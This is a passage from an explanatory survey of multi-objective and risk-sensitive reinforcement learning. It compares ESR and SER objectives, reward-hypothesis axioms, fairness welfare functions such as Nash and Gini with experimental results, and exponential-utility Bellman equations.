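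| ESR | Average of a function of the return vector | Making a trajectory at least 50% likely, with no preference for more |
| SER | Function of the expected return vector | Some strict priorities between objectives |

In this comparison, SER can express every ordering that ESR can. A stationary policy's occupancy measure determines its action probabilities in every state it visits, and therefore the probability of each trajectory and the policy's ESR score. SER can use a separate reward for each possible transition, equal to 1 when that transition occurs and 0 otherwise. The expected return vector is then the occupancy measure itself, and an aggregator can map each vector to the corresponding ESR score.

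This construction needs |S|·|A|·|S| reward functions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. A taxi problem with two locations and two actions needs 8, but a problem with 100 states and 10 actions needs 100,000. The aggregator can be any function, however irregular, and in effect it has to contain the solution to the original scoring problem. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that specifying and optimising so many rewards may be infeasible. Some of their other proofs need returns of unlimited precision, which no computer can store.

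The restriction to stationary policies matters even more for ESR, because its best policies often need memory. The endless taxi's coin toss and the stationary policy with the same occupancy measure have different ESR scores, but every SER objective scores them equally. So once policies may use memory, SER can no longer express everything that ESR can.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

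Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a received scalar signal. Bowling and colleagues worked out what has to be true of someone's preferences for this to hold. They start from preferences between lotteries over finite histories, and list five axioms:

- Completeness: any two lotteries are comparable, even if only as equally good.
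- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting a transition t in front of two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, whatever the two futures are.

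The first four are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They hold exactly when the preferences maximise the expected value of some utility u. Bowling and colleagues prove that adding the fifth is equivalent to the existence of a Markov reward r such that, for any transition t followed by a history h,

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

ESR with a nonlinear aggregator satisfies the first four axioms but generally violates the fifth. In the product example from Peng and colleagues, (1, 1) scores 1 point higher than (10, 0) for an agent with no reward so far, but 89 points lower after a transition with reward (0, 10). This violates the fifth axiom because multiplying 1 by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot give −89.

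Because γ(t) can vary between transitions, this framework accommodates some aims that a fixed discount factor can't. Suppose the utility of an undiscounted total G is 1 − e^(−G), a standard risk-averse form, and no reward is negative. Then

1 − e^(−(r + G)) = (1 − e^(−r)) + e^(−r)·(1 − e^(−G))

so a Markov reward of 1 − e^(−r) with a discount of e^(−r) reproduces it. This is compatible with the theorem of Skalse and Abate, which rules out exponential utility only when both returns use the same fixed discount factor.

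Constraints on averages break independence and continuity, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. A simpler example has three options, each with a profit to maximise and a safety margin whose average must not be negative. Option A gives (1, 0), B gives (3, −1) and C gives (0, 1). A is better than B because B violates the constraint. Mixing each equally with C gives (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0). Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the one with B is better, which breaks independence. Continuity fails because C ranks between A and B, but any mixture of A and B with even a small chance of B violates the constraint, so none is as good as C.

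Bowling and colleagues illustrate risk sensitivity with an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. To do this, it must remember the first reward. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and propose adding the first reward to the state.

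That recovers the best policy but not the whole ranking, because a variance penalty also violates independence. If the score is the mean minus the variance, a certain 0 scores 0, and so does an equal chance of 0 or 2. An equal mixture of the two gives 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.75, so it scores −0.25.

An aim can be reasonable even if it breaks an axiom. Subramani and colleagues suggest that if preferences ought to satisfy independence and continuity, there may be little to gain from objectives that aren't functions of single trajectories. But a company that pools the results of thousands of runs cares about the pooled result, and its preferences over pools can satisfy independence even though its preferences over single runs, scored by SER, don't.

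### Objectives that discount the future differently

Even a plain sum can need more than a Markov reward if the objectives have different discount factors, as Pitis (2023) shows in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. An agent chooses each day between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

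| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But if the agent recalculates the next day in the same way, it will again prefer to play first. By putting off work every day, it ends up following the worst plan in the table.

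Pitis proves that this conflict is general. He assumes that each objective and the combination satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the combination is indifferent whenever every objective is, and that today's preferences about tomorrow match tomorrow's own. Harsanyi's theorem then makes the combined value a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Suppose two futures differ by Δ₁ on one objective and Δ₂ on the other. Delaying both futures by one step must give

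γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂) = w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂

where γ is the combined discount factor. This can hold for all differences only if γ = γ₁ = γ₂. If the objectives belong to different people, there is no reason to expect that.

The remedy is for the agent to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each step. On the second day, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. This adds only one number per objective to the state, and if the discount factors are constant, adding just the time step is enough.

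But the plan then follows the first day's preferences forever. Pitis compares this to a dictatorship of the first period and proposes gradually reducing the old weights, which gives later preferences some influence but means the plan is no longer perfectly consistent.

### Is reward enough?

The best-known dispute about scalar rewards is about intelligence more than the ranking of policies. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and social skills to protect them. An agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might eventually learn about tides, build tools and found a company. The paper, which Sutton co-authored, distinguishes this proposal from the reward hypothesis because it is about the abilities that arise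 from pursuing a goal, not which goals a reward can represent.

Silver and colleagues claim that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as risk-averse and risk-seeking utilities. They treat multi-objective and risk-sensitive learning as special cases of the general problem of maximising reward, and expect a solution to that problem to cover them.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that scalar rewards are a special case of vector rewards, rather than the reverse, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. They point out that weighted sums miss some of the best trade-offs and that no scalar can represent strict priorities in general. They also argue that an agent that sees each reward separately can adapt when preferences change. For example, the recycling robot gets a total reward of 0 both for doing nothing and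 for collecting three cans but needing one rescue. If its owner later increases the penalty for rescues, the robot can't tell from the totals alone which past days would now score lower.

The theorems support Vamplew and colleagues on representation, but less fully in the setting Silver and colleagues use, where both the agent and its environment can depend on the whole history. There, a scalar reward can represent any ESR objective, including a risk-averse utility of the return, but it still can't represent nonlinear SER. These results don't refute the claim about intelligence, because an agent could become highly capable by maximising a reward that represents nobody's real aims.

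Vamplew and colleagues also cite the separate drives of animals, such as hunger and thirst. The brain may convert these drives to something like a common scale, but the weight of each varies with the animal's condition. This is good evidence against fixed weights, but weaker evidence against a scalar reward, which could depend on a state that includes hunger. They concede that an agent trained on a single reward might develop its own internal reward vector, as evolution produced animals with many drives, but they argue that designing the vector directly is more practical.

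In their safety argument, Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector with the thought experiment of a machine that turns all available resources into paperclips. That machine is dangerous mainly because of what its reward omits. A vector of pebbles and speed would omit safety too, and a weighted sum could include it. They argue more convincingly that separate rewards are easier to specify correctly and let an agent explain which trade-off it made, though they offer no experiments on either point.

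### What a larger state can restore

A defender of scalar rewards can reply that the state was too small. For ESR this is correct, because telescoping rewards on the augmented state add up to the score. These rewards also avoid the objection to the tree-shaped case, that the designer has to work out which states go with which totals. The augmented state contains the totals, so the same rule works in any environment.

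For some other aims, no enlargement is enough:

| Aim | Addition to the state | Can a scalar reward then reproduce the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear function of each trajectory's totals (ESR) | Accumulated reward and time | Yes |
| Sum of totals with different constant discount factors | Time | Yes |
| Nonlinear function of average totals (SER) | None is enough | Not in general |
| Highest average return within a limit on another average | None is enough | Not in general |
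| Average return minus a variance penalty | None is enough | Not in general |

In the last three cases, the score of a lottery over trajectories isn't the average of the trajectories' scores. The expected sum of rewards is always such an average, even if the reward depends on the whole trajectory. The designer could add a visible coin to the state and reward getting (9, 1) on heads and (1, 9) on tails. That would make the right policy optimal, but the designer would have to solve the problem first to choose those rewards, and the rest of the ranking would still be wrong.

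Even where the reply succeeds, it has to expand the state because a scalar reward based on the original state wasn't enough. This moves the vector from the reward into the state, and someone still has to measure each objective and choose the aggregator. The agent also has a larger problem to solve and needs reward measurements after training.

Aims that depend on the whole history are the hardest to express as a scalar reward. Bowling and colleagues note that for any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms, the change in utility at each step is a suitable history-dependent reward. But computing it can require remembering the complete history, which may be impossible for any bounded agent or observer. By Pitis's estimate for a naive expansion of the state space, 10 states, 4 actions and histories of length 20 allow up to about 14²⁰, or 8 × 10²², combinations.

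For SER, the closest substitute is to treat a batch of runs as one long trajectory and carry the totals over from each run to the next, so that the agent can balance one run against another. The agent would need memory that persists between runs, and copies running in parallel would have to share their totals.

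## Fairness: welfare functions over several users

If each objective is the total reward of one user, the aggregator determines how the agent weighs one user's gain against another's loss. Economists call such an aggregator a welfare function. Fan and colleagues describe a logistics company whose agent maximises completed deliveries. Deliveries increase, but customers in some places complain that their service has got much worse. When the engineers raise the reward for delivering there, the agent starts neglecting other places. Similarly, a small change in the weights moved the taxi from one neighbourhood to the other.

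### Requirements for a fair aggregator

Fan and colleagues take three requirements from research on dividing goods fairly:

- Monotonicity: if one user's total rises and nobody's falls, welfare rises.
- Symmetry: exchanging two users' totals leaves welfare unchanged.
- The Pigou–Dalton principle: moving reward from a better-off user to a worse-off one raises welfare, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

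A sum with equal weights is monotone and symmetric, but a transfer between users leaves it unchanged, so it fails the Pigou–Dalton principle. It also ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4). Unequal weights also break symmetry.

The Pigou–Dalton principle covers only transfers that leave the total reward unchanged. It doesn't determine whether (10, 0) or (4, 4) is better, because the total is two units lower in the equal outcome. Welfare functions that meet all three requirements can still differ in how much total reward they give up for a more equal result.

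### From the average to the minimum

Power means are a family of welfare functions with one adjustable number, p. For n users with totals v₁, …, vₙ,

W(v) = ((v₁^p + … + vₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the average, or utilitarian welfare. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the smallest total, or egalitarian welfare. If all totals are positive, every finite p below 1 satisfies the three requirements.

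The minimum of the users' totals violates monotonicity, because raising (5, 5) to (5, 9) leaves it at 5. It also doesn't change after a transfer between two users who are both above the minimum. A stricter version called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest totals, then the third-lowest, and so on. Fan and colleagues describe egalitarian welfare as leximin, while Peng and colleagues use the plain minimum.

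The generalised Gini function is another way to interpolate between the average and the minimum. It sorts the totals from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with larger weights on lower totals. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) lists its limiting cases: equal weights give the utilitarian average, putting all the weight on the lowest total gives the minimum, and weights that fall off ever more steeply give leximin. If the weights are positive and strictly decreasing, the function meets all three requirements.

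Suppose an agent serving two users can reach three outcomes:

| Aggregator | (14, 1) | (9, 4) | (5, 5) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, p = 1 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5 | (14, 1) |
| Nash, p → 0 | 3.74 | 6 | 5 | (9, 4) |
| Power mean, p = −10 | 1.07 | 4.29 | 5 | (5, 5) |
| Egalitarian | 1 | 4 | 5 | (5, 5) |
| Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5 | (9, 4) |
| Gini, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 5 | (5, 5) |

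The middle outcome has the highest power mean for p between about −2.6 and 0.7, and the highest Gini score when the weight on the lower total is between 0.625 and 0.8.

An ordinary weighted sum can also select (9, 4), for example with weight 0.3 on the first user and 0.7 on the second. But those weights are tied to particular users, so if the options become (1, 14), (4, 9) and (5, 5), the same weights select (1, 14), the most unequal option. The Gini function gives weight 0.7 to whichever user is worse off and 0.3 to the other, so it selects (4, 9).

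### How each aggregator changes behaviour

A utilitarian agent maximizes the sum of users' rewards, so it favors whoever is easiest to serve. Under Nash welfare, an extra unit for a user is worth about 1/v on the logarithmic scale, where v is that user's total. A unit for someone with 20 therefore counts about five times as much as a unit for someone with 100. The agent will take four units from the better-off user to give the other one unit, since 96 × 21 is more than 100 × 20, but it won't take six. How much it will take depends on how far behind the other user is.

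With a Gini weight of 0.8 on the worse-off user and 0.2 on the other, the agent will take up to four units from the better-off user for each unit it gives the worse-off user, however large the gap between them. The weights swap when the users' order reverses, so the agent has a reason to bring them level and then keep them close.

Past reward can reverse the choice here too. In an example from Siddique and colleagues with these weights, the users have accumulated (10, 0), and the agent chooses between adding (0, 10) and adding (5, 5). The equal split (5, 5) scores higher on its own, but it keeps the existing gap between the users and leads to (15, 5), which scores 7. Adding (0, 10) leads to (10, 10), which scores 10.

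An egalitarian agent will give up any amount of other users' reward to raise the lowest total. It also ignores gains that don't raise that total. If one delivery address becomes unreachable while its customer has the lowest total, nothing the agent does for the other customers can change the agent's score, so it has no reason to keep delivering. Leximin, Nash welfare (if no total is zero) and the Gini function all still count the other customers' gains.

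None of these functions requires the agent to alternate strictly between users. Suppose the two-neighbourhood taxi has 12 steps. If it drives to the other neighbourhood after every ride, it spends half its time driving and finishes with (3, 3). If it serves six rides in A, drives once and serves five in B, it finishes with (6, 5), which is better for both. Fan and colleagues observe the same difference in their larger taxi problem, where a good stationary policy has to make a long loop through all the routes, while an agent that remembers its totals can stay on one route for several trips. Serving A first makes passengers in B wait longer at the start. A welfare function of final totals does not depend on waiting times, so a designer who cares about them has to include them in the rewards.

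### Units, zeros and losses

Nash welfare has the practical advantage of scale invariance. Multiplying one user's rewards by a positive constant multiplies the Nash welfare of every outcome by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same. If the second user's rewards in the table were three times as large, the outcomes would be (14, 3), (9, 12) and (5, 15). The utilitarian choice would change from the first outcome to the second, and the egalitarian choice would change from the third to the second, while the Nash choice would remain the second.

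This helps when the units are arbitrary, as they often are for hand-written rewards, but it is a drawback when the units carry information. For example, if one user really does benefit three times as much from each ride, Nash welfare can't take that into account.

Nash welfare still depends on where each user's zero point is set. Adding 10 to the second user's total in every outcome gives (14, 11), (9, 14) and (5, 15), and Nash welfare then selects the first, with a product of 154. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as having nothing. By contrast, adding the same amount to everyone's total doesn't change how the Gini function ranks outcomes, so it can handle negative totals, but it needs a common unit for all users.

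If any user's total reward is zero, Nash welfare is zero whatever the others receive, so (0, 1000) ties with (0, 0). Negative totals cause a worse problem, because two of them multiply to a positive number, so (−3, −3) has the same product as (3, 3). Fan and colleagues therefore consider only policies whose accumulated rewards are never negative.

Adding a small constant λ to each total before taking logarithms removes the problem with zeros, but the size of λ affects how much a user's first unit of reward counts. Peng and colleagues use λ = 10⁻⁸ in their taxi experiments, which makes giving a user their first unit of reward worth about as much as multiplying another user's total by 100 million. The constant also makes scale invariance only approximate.

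### One prize and two claimants

Whether a random policy can be fair depends on whether fairness applies to each outcome or to expected totals. Suppose two people want one indivisible good, worth 1 to whoever gets it. The agent can give it to the first person or toss a fair coin. Under ESR with a symmetric aggregator, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same score, so the toss scores the same as giving the good to the first person. Under SER, the toss is scored by its expected totals, (0.5, 0.5), which score higher than (1, 0) for every aggregator that satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle.

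In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), Diamond used a case in which only one of two people can receive a good to challenge Harsanyi's theorem, specifically its premise that society's preferences satisfy the independence axiom. If society is indifferent about which person gets the good, the axiom requires it to be indifferent between either outcome and any lottery over the two. The objection, as Epstein and Segal explain it in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), is that many people would strictly prefer a coin toss because it gives both claimants a fair chance. The same objection can be made to a nonlinear aggregator under ESR, since ESR also satisfies independence.

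Harsanyi replied in 1975 that if artificial randomisation had moral value, highly counterintuitive policies would follow. Epstein and Segal call his arguments cogent but still defend the preference for a coin toss. They replace independence with two conditions. The first, mixture symmetry, is weaker than independence. Under this condition, if two options are equally good for society, a lottery with chances of 1/3 and 2/3 is as good as one with the chances reversed. The second contradicts independence. Under it, if two options are equally good for society but some people strictly prefer one and others strictly prefer the other, an even lottery between them is strictly better than either.

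Together with continuity and respect for unanimous preferences, these conditions hold exactly when social welfare is a quadratic function of expected utilities that increases in each and favours averages over extremes. This is a form of SER. The quadratic shape comes from mixture symmetry. As the odds of a lottery between two options change, the expected utilities move along a straight line, and a quadratic function along a line is a parabola. If the two options give equal welfare, the parabola is symmetric about the even lottery, which is therefore best.

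With two users and positive expected totals, Nash welfare under SER fits the theory because the product of the totals is quadratic. With three users the product is cubic and generally doesn't fit. The egalitarian rule, which scores an outcome by its smallest total, can fail even with two users. It gives (4, 1) and (1, 2) the same score of 1. Choosing (4, 1) a third of the time and (1, 2) otherwise gives an average of (2, 1.67), which scores 1.67, while choosing (4, 1) two thirds of the time gives (3, 1.33), which scores 1.33. A quadratic function that scored (4, 1) and (1, 2) equally would also score these two averages equally.

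Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, defends judging final outcomes. His criterion replaces each outcome with its equal-equivalent, the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and takes the expected value. In reinforcement learning terms, this is ESR with a particular scale. A power mean is an equal-equivalent because it gives (x, x) the score x. The criterion therefore averages the geometric mean rather than the sum of logarithms, while ESR alone allows either. Fleurbaey also considers how to allow for fair chances within this approach.

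Another reply is to include the procedure in the description of the outcome, so that losing a fair toss differs from being passed over. According to *Treating Broome Fairly*, the philosopher John Broome holds that fairness is about how to treat people's claims to a good. If an equal chance partly respects a claim, the chance is part of what each person receives. For a learning agent, this would mean adding an objective for each user's chance of winning. The agent could then gain from the toss even under ESR, but the designer would have to decide how much value to give that chance.

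Respecting users' unanimous preferences before uncertainty is resolved (ex ante) can also conflict with respecting them afterwards (ex post). Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that society can do both under risk, where probabilities are known, but not under uncertainty. For ESR with a nonlinear aggregator, the conflict appears even with known probabilities, as an example from Fan and colleagues shows. One policy flips a coin and gives two users rewards of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, while a deterministic policy gives each user slightly less than 0.5, say 0.4. With Nash welfare, the coin flip scores 0 under ESR and the deterministic policy scores 0.4. Fan and colleagues present this as a reason to use ESR, because the coin flip is unfair in every episode. But each user expects 0.5 from the coin flip, so if they care only about expected reward, ESR selects the policy that both users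 like less.

The case for ESR is stronger when the agent can balance many goods between users. Suppose ten identical goods arrive one at a time during an episode. Tossing a coin for each gives both users five on average, but in about 11% of episodes one of them gets two or fewer. Alternating the goods always gives (5, 5), so neither user loses any expected reward. SER with Nash welfare scores both policies 5, while ESR scores the tosses about 4.72 and alternation 5. Diamond's objection applies when the agent can't divide a good or balance it with later ones, because ESR then scores a coin toss and outright favouritism equally.

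### Taxi and resource-gathering experiments

Fan and colleagues tested their welfare Q-learning method with Nash welfare in two grid worlds. In one, a taxi carries one passenger at a time, and each route between an origin and a destination counts as a user. In the other, the agent collects gold, gems and swords that appear and disappear at random. They averaged the results over 50 runs, with 10,000 steps per episode.

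They compared welfare Q-learning with three baselines. The first maximised a weighted sum, using the weights that a grid search found best for Nash welfare. The second used the table that welfare Q-learning had learned but ignored accumulated reward. The third was a mixture policy that served one objective at a time and switched at fixed intervals.

Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare in both worlds and the second-highest average reward in the taxi world. The weighted sum had the highest average reward in the taxi world but the lowest Nash welfare, since no weights made the agent serve every route. The mixture policy did nearly as well as welfare Q-learning in the taxi world, because working on one route at a time works well for a taxi. That result depended on a search for the right interval, 227 steps, which the learning curves don't include. In the resource world the mixture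 did worse on Nash welfare, because an agent looking only for gold doesn't collect the gems it passes.

The resource world also tested scale invariance. With equal rewards for all three resources, the agent trained on the weighted sum mostly ignored swords. When the reward for a sword rose to 50, it gathered swords and ignored gems. The agent trained on Nash welfare collected a similar mix in both cases.

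Peng and colleagues used a similar taxi on a 15 × 15 grid, with 100 steps per episode and two to five queues of passengers. They compared their planning algorithm, RAVI, with a weighted sum, welfare Q-learning and two mixture policies that gave each queue an equal share of the time. They ran each method from ten random initialisations. The table gives average scores under ESR.

| Aggregator and number of queues | RAVI | Best baseline | Weighted sum |
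|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, 2 | 7.555 | 6.406 (mixture) | 0.000 |
| Nash, 3 | 4.996 | 3.461 (mixture) | 0.000 |
| Nash, 4 | 2.191 | 1.601 (welfare Q-learning) | 0.000 |
| Nash, 5 | 2.308 | 1.181 (welfare Q-learning) | 0.000 |
| Egalitarian, 2 | 3.000 | 4.065 (mixture) | 0.000 |
| Egalitarian, 3 | 2.000 | 2.030 (mixture) | 0.000 |
| Egalitarian, 4 | 1.700 | 0.634 (mixture) | 0.000 |
| Egalitarian, 5 | 1.700 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

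The zeros for the weighted sum mean that in every run, at least one queue got no rides. Nash welfare is then zero however well the agent served the other queues. This baseline used only equal weights, so the result is narrower than that of Fan and colleagues, who searched over weights.

The baseline also seems to have failed to maximise its own objective, the equally weighted sum of rewards. With two queues, it scored 7.833 on the power mean with p = 0.9, which corresponds to a total reward of about 17 from one queue and nothing from the other. RAVI scored 9.628 on the same measure, which requires a total of at least 19. A policy that maximised the equally weighted sum would have reached at least that total, so part of the gap between the two methods comes from imperfect learning.

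With two queues, RAVI scored lower on egalitarian welfare than both mixture policies, the weaker of which scored 3.483. With three queues it also scored lower, but the gap was tiny compared with the variation between runs. In the two-queue case, RAVI found a better egalitarian policy when it maximised the power mean with p = −10 than when it maximised egalitarian welfare directly. Its power mean was 5.279, exactly what totals of 5 and 6 would give. With two users this mean is at most 1.072 times the minimum, so the worse-off queue must have received at least 4.9 on average.

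A similar inconsistency appears with three queues. The power mean with p = 0.001 is almost the same as Nash welfare, but RAVI scored only 3.307 on it, below a mixture policy's 3.462 and far below its own Nash score of 4.996. RAVI's guarantee doesn't rule out such failures, because for two objectives over 100 steps, with the spacing of 1 that Peng and colleagues used, the bound on the rounding loss is 200, far more than any score in the table. The experiments are good evidence that equal weights can leave a queue with nothing and that RAVI often does better, but they are not good evidence that RAVI's policies are close to optimal.

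### When linear weights can find a fair policy

A designer may not know in advance how much weight the worst-off user should get. Multi-policy methods learn a set of policies so that someone can choose among them later. Many look for the convex coverage set, which contains every policy that is best for some fixed weights on the objectives. Siddique and colleagues argue that for concave, piecewise-linear welfare functions such as the Gini function, this set always contains a fairest policy.

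The claim is true under SER if the set of policies includes stochastic ones. A fairest policy must be Pareto optimal, because the Gini function is monotone. In the discounted setting, the expected returns that stochastic policies can achieve form a convex set, so every policy that is Pareto optimal among them maximises some weighted sum of the users' expected returns. The same argument works for any monotone aggregator, piecewise linear or not.

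The fairest deterministic policy may not be optimal for any fixed weights. Suppose three actions return (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), and the Gini weights are 0.8 on the lower return and 0.2 on the higher. The outer actions score 2.6 and (4, 4) scores 4, so (4, 4) is the fairest deterministic choice, but no fixed weights select it. If random policies are allowed, the best option is to choose between the outer actions with a fair coin, which returns (5, 5) on average and scores 5. The coin belongs to the convex coverage set, but only because it ties with (9, 1) and (1, 9) at equal weights. An algorithm that keeps one deterministic policy for each choice of weights would store only the outer actions and miss the coin.

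The published proof takes one ordering of the users at a time and finds the best policy for the corresponding weights, but that policy may change the ordering. For example, with weight 0.2 on the first user and 0.8 on the second, the best action is (1, 9). This leaves the first user worse off, so the Gini function would now give that user the larger weight. Siddique and colleagues do show elsewhere in the paper that mixing deterministic policies can be fairer than using any one of them. They also list as a limitation that linear preference weights may miss concave parts of the Pareto front.

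Their algorithms train a single neural network that takes the weights as an input, and choose actions using the Gini function instead of a weighted sum. One version adds accumulated reward to the state, and another does this and also uses a stochastic policy. They tested the algorithms on three problems: protecting both sea otters and the abalones they eat, gathering three resources, and advertising seven products. Over five random seeds, the new methods had higher Gini scores than three existing multi-policy methods on all three problems, and the version with both accumulated reward and a stochastic policy scored highest.

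The existing methods were not trained for fairness, so their lower Gini scores are unsurprising. A better test is whether training for fairness made the learned set of policies worse in other ways. Siddique and colleagues measured hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that the learned policies dominate. In resource gathering, the version with memory and randomness scored 24.4, against 17.5 for the best existing method. The differences in the two-species domain (2.91 against 2.82) and in advertising (10.62 against 10.55) were within the variation between seeds. Training for fairness did not visibly reduce hypervolume, at least for that version. The simplest version scored lower than the best existing method in every domain.

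### Making a trained policy fairer at run time

Retraining a policy whenever the definition of fairness changes is expensive. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave the original policy unchanged and adjust its action probabilities while it runs. The original policy π has learned to maximise the plain sum of rewards. A second, smaller network called QFair estimates how much each action will add to Gini welfare, given the state s and the accumulated reward R. The adjusted policy picks action a with probability proportional to

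π(a | s) · exp(λ · Q(s, R, a))

where Q is QFair's estimate and λ sets the strength of the correction. At λ = 0 the original policy remains, and a larger λ shifts probability towards actions that help users who are behind. QFair learns from recorded runs of the original policy with some random actions added, using telescoping rewards. The agent still has to observe each user's reward separately after deployment.

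Siddique and colleagues argue for maximizing the welfare of expected returns (SER). They say that the expected welfare (ESR) used by Fan and colleagues can't guarantee fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear, but SER uses the same function. Because the Gini function is concave, a policy's SER is never below its ESR, so a high ESR guarantees a high SER but not the reverse. The central theorem of Siddique and colleagues also concerns ESR, because the telescoping rewards add up to the welfare of each trajectory. QFair therefore trains for ESR, while the evaluation averages the return vectors before applying the Gini function, as in SER.

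They tested the method on policies from three standard algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN, and compared it with versions of the same algorithms trained directly on the Gini function. In the task with two species, the adjusted policies had the most equal populations of all the methods and the highest minimum population. The other domains were a maze of four rooms with three resources and a field with four crops that regrow at different speeds. The results for PPO there were less favourable:

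| Domain | Policy | Total reward | Lowest objective | Highest objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | Original | 290 | 0.03 | 263 |
| Four rooms | Adjusted at run time | 296 | 0.22 | 208 |
| Four rooms | Trained on Gini | 280 | 57.05 | 146 |
| Crops | Original | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Crops | Adjusted at run time | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Crops | Trained on Gini | 483 | 52.12 | 203 |

The adjustment raised total reward and reduced overall inequality in both domains, but the worst-off objective still received almost nothing. Siddique and colleagues describe the adjusted policies as both fair and efficient. The crop policy is hardly fairer than the original by the egalitarian standard, because the extra reward went to crops other than the one with the least.

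QFair's design may explain this. It estimates what will happen if the agent takes one action and then behaves much like the original policy. If a neglected crop is ten steps away and the original policy never goes there, a single step towards it appears to gain nothing. The formula also gives zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the original policy, and it needs a large correction for an action with a probability close to zero.

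Training directly on the Gini function didn't reliably protect the worst-off objective either. The lowest crop total was 0.00 with A2C and 0.05 with DQN, and the lowest resource total in the four rooms was 2.79 with A2C and 0.24 with DQN. Only PPO learned to serve every objective in these two domains, so the learning algorithm mattered as much as the welfare function.

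## Risk: utilities and risk measures over one return

Even with only one reward, a nonlinear aggregator can change what an agent does when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent can take 5 for certain or an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, so an agent that maximises its expected return accepts it. An agent that maximises the average square root of its return takes the 5, because √5 is about 2.24 and the average square root for the gamble is about 1.66. An agent that maximises the average square of its return accepts the gamble, and would do so even if the prize fell to 8, which would lower the gamble's average return to 4.

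Researchers who study risk usually call the aggregator a utility. A concave utility, such as the square root, makes an agent risk-averse, and a convex one, such as the square, makes it risk-seeking. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. For an equal chance of 11 or 0, it is 2.75 with the square root and about 7.78 with the square. These effects arise under ESR but not SER, because SER applies the utility to the average return, so any increasing utility ranks policies by that average.

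### When the running total matters

Suppose the utility is the logarithm of the final total, and the agent can accept or refuse one last gamble that adds 1.5 or subtracts 1 with equal probability. At a total of x, accepting is better exactly when (x + 1.5)(x − 1) > x², or x > 3. An agent with 2 should therefore refuse, since 3.5 × 1 < 4, while one with 10 should accept, since 11.5 × 9 > 100. The agent has to know its total to choose optimally. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, solve such problems using an ordinary decision process with a larger state.

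The exponential utility e^(λG)/λ is an exception, where G is the return and λ is negative for a cautious agent and positive for a risk-seeking one. A total of x multiplies the scores of accepting and refusing by the same factor, e^(λx), so it can't affect the choice. The agent accepts the gamble at every total with λ = −0.2 and refuses it at every total with λ = −0.5, with the switch at about −0.33. This is convenient, but it is odd as a description of attitudes to money, because few people would treat a gamble the same way with 10 in the bank as with 10 million.

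The certainty equivalent under exponential utility is (1/λ)·log E[e^(λG)]. For the gamble on 11 or nothing it covers almost the whole range between the two outcomes:

| λ | −1 | −0.2 | −0.02 | close to 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | 0.69 | 2.94 | 5.20 | 5.50 | 8.06 | 10.31 |

### A Bellman equation that multiplies

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, gave algorithms for maximising a certainty equivalent with constant risk sensitivity, both for tasks of fixed length and for endless ones. Their approach works because an exponential turns sums into products. If r is the next reward and G′ is the return after it, then

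e^(λ(r + G′)) = e^(λr) · e^(λG′)

For a cautious agent, let W(s, t) be the lowest expected value of e^(λG) that any policy can reach from state s with t steps left. (Lowest is best here because λ is negative.) With no steps left W is 1, and before that

W(s, t) = the minimum, over actions a, of E[e^(λr) · W(s′, t − 1)]

The ordinary Bellman equation adds the next reward to the value of the next state, while this one multiplies by it. Writing V for (1/λ)·log W turns W into a certainty equivalent:

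V(s, t) = the maximum, over actions a, of (1/λ)·log E[e^(λ(r + V(s′, t − 1)))]

As λ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary equation. The accumulated reward appears nowhere, so the best policy needs only the state and the time left.

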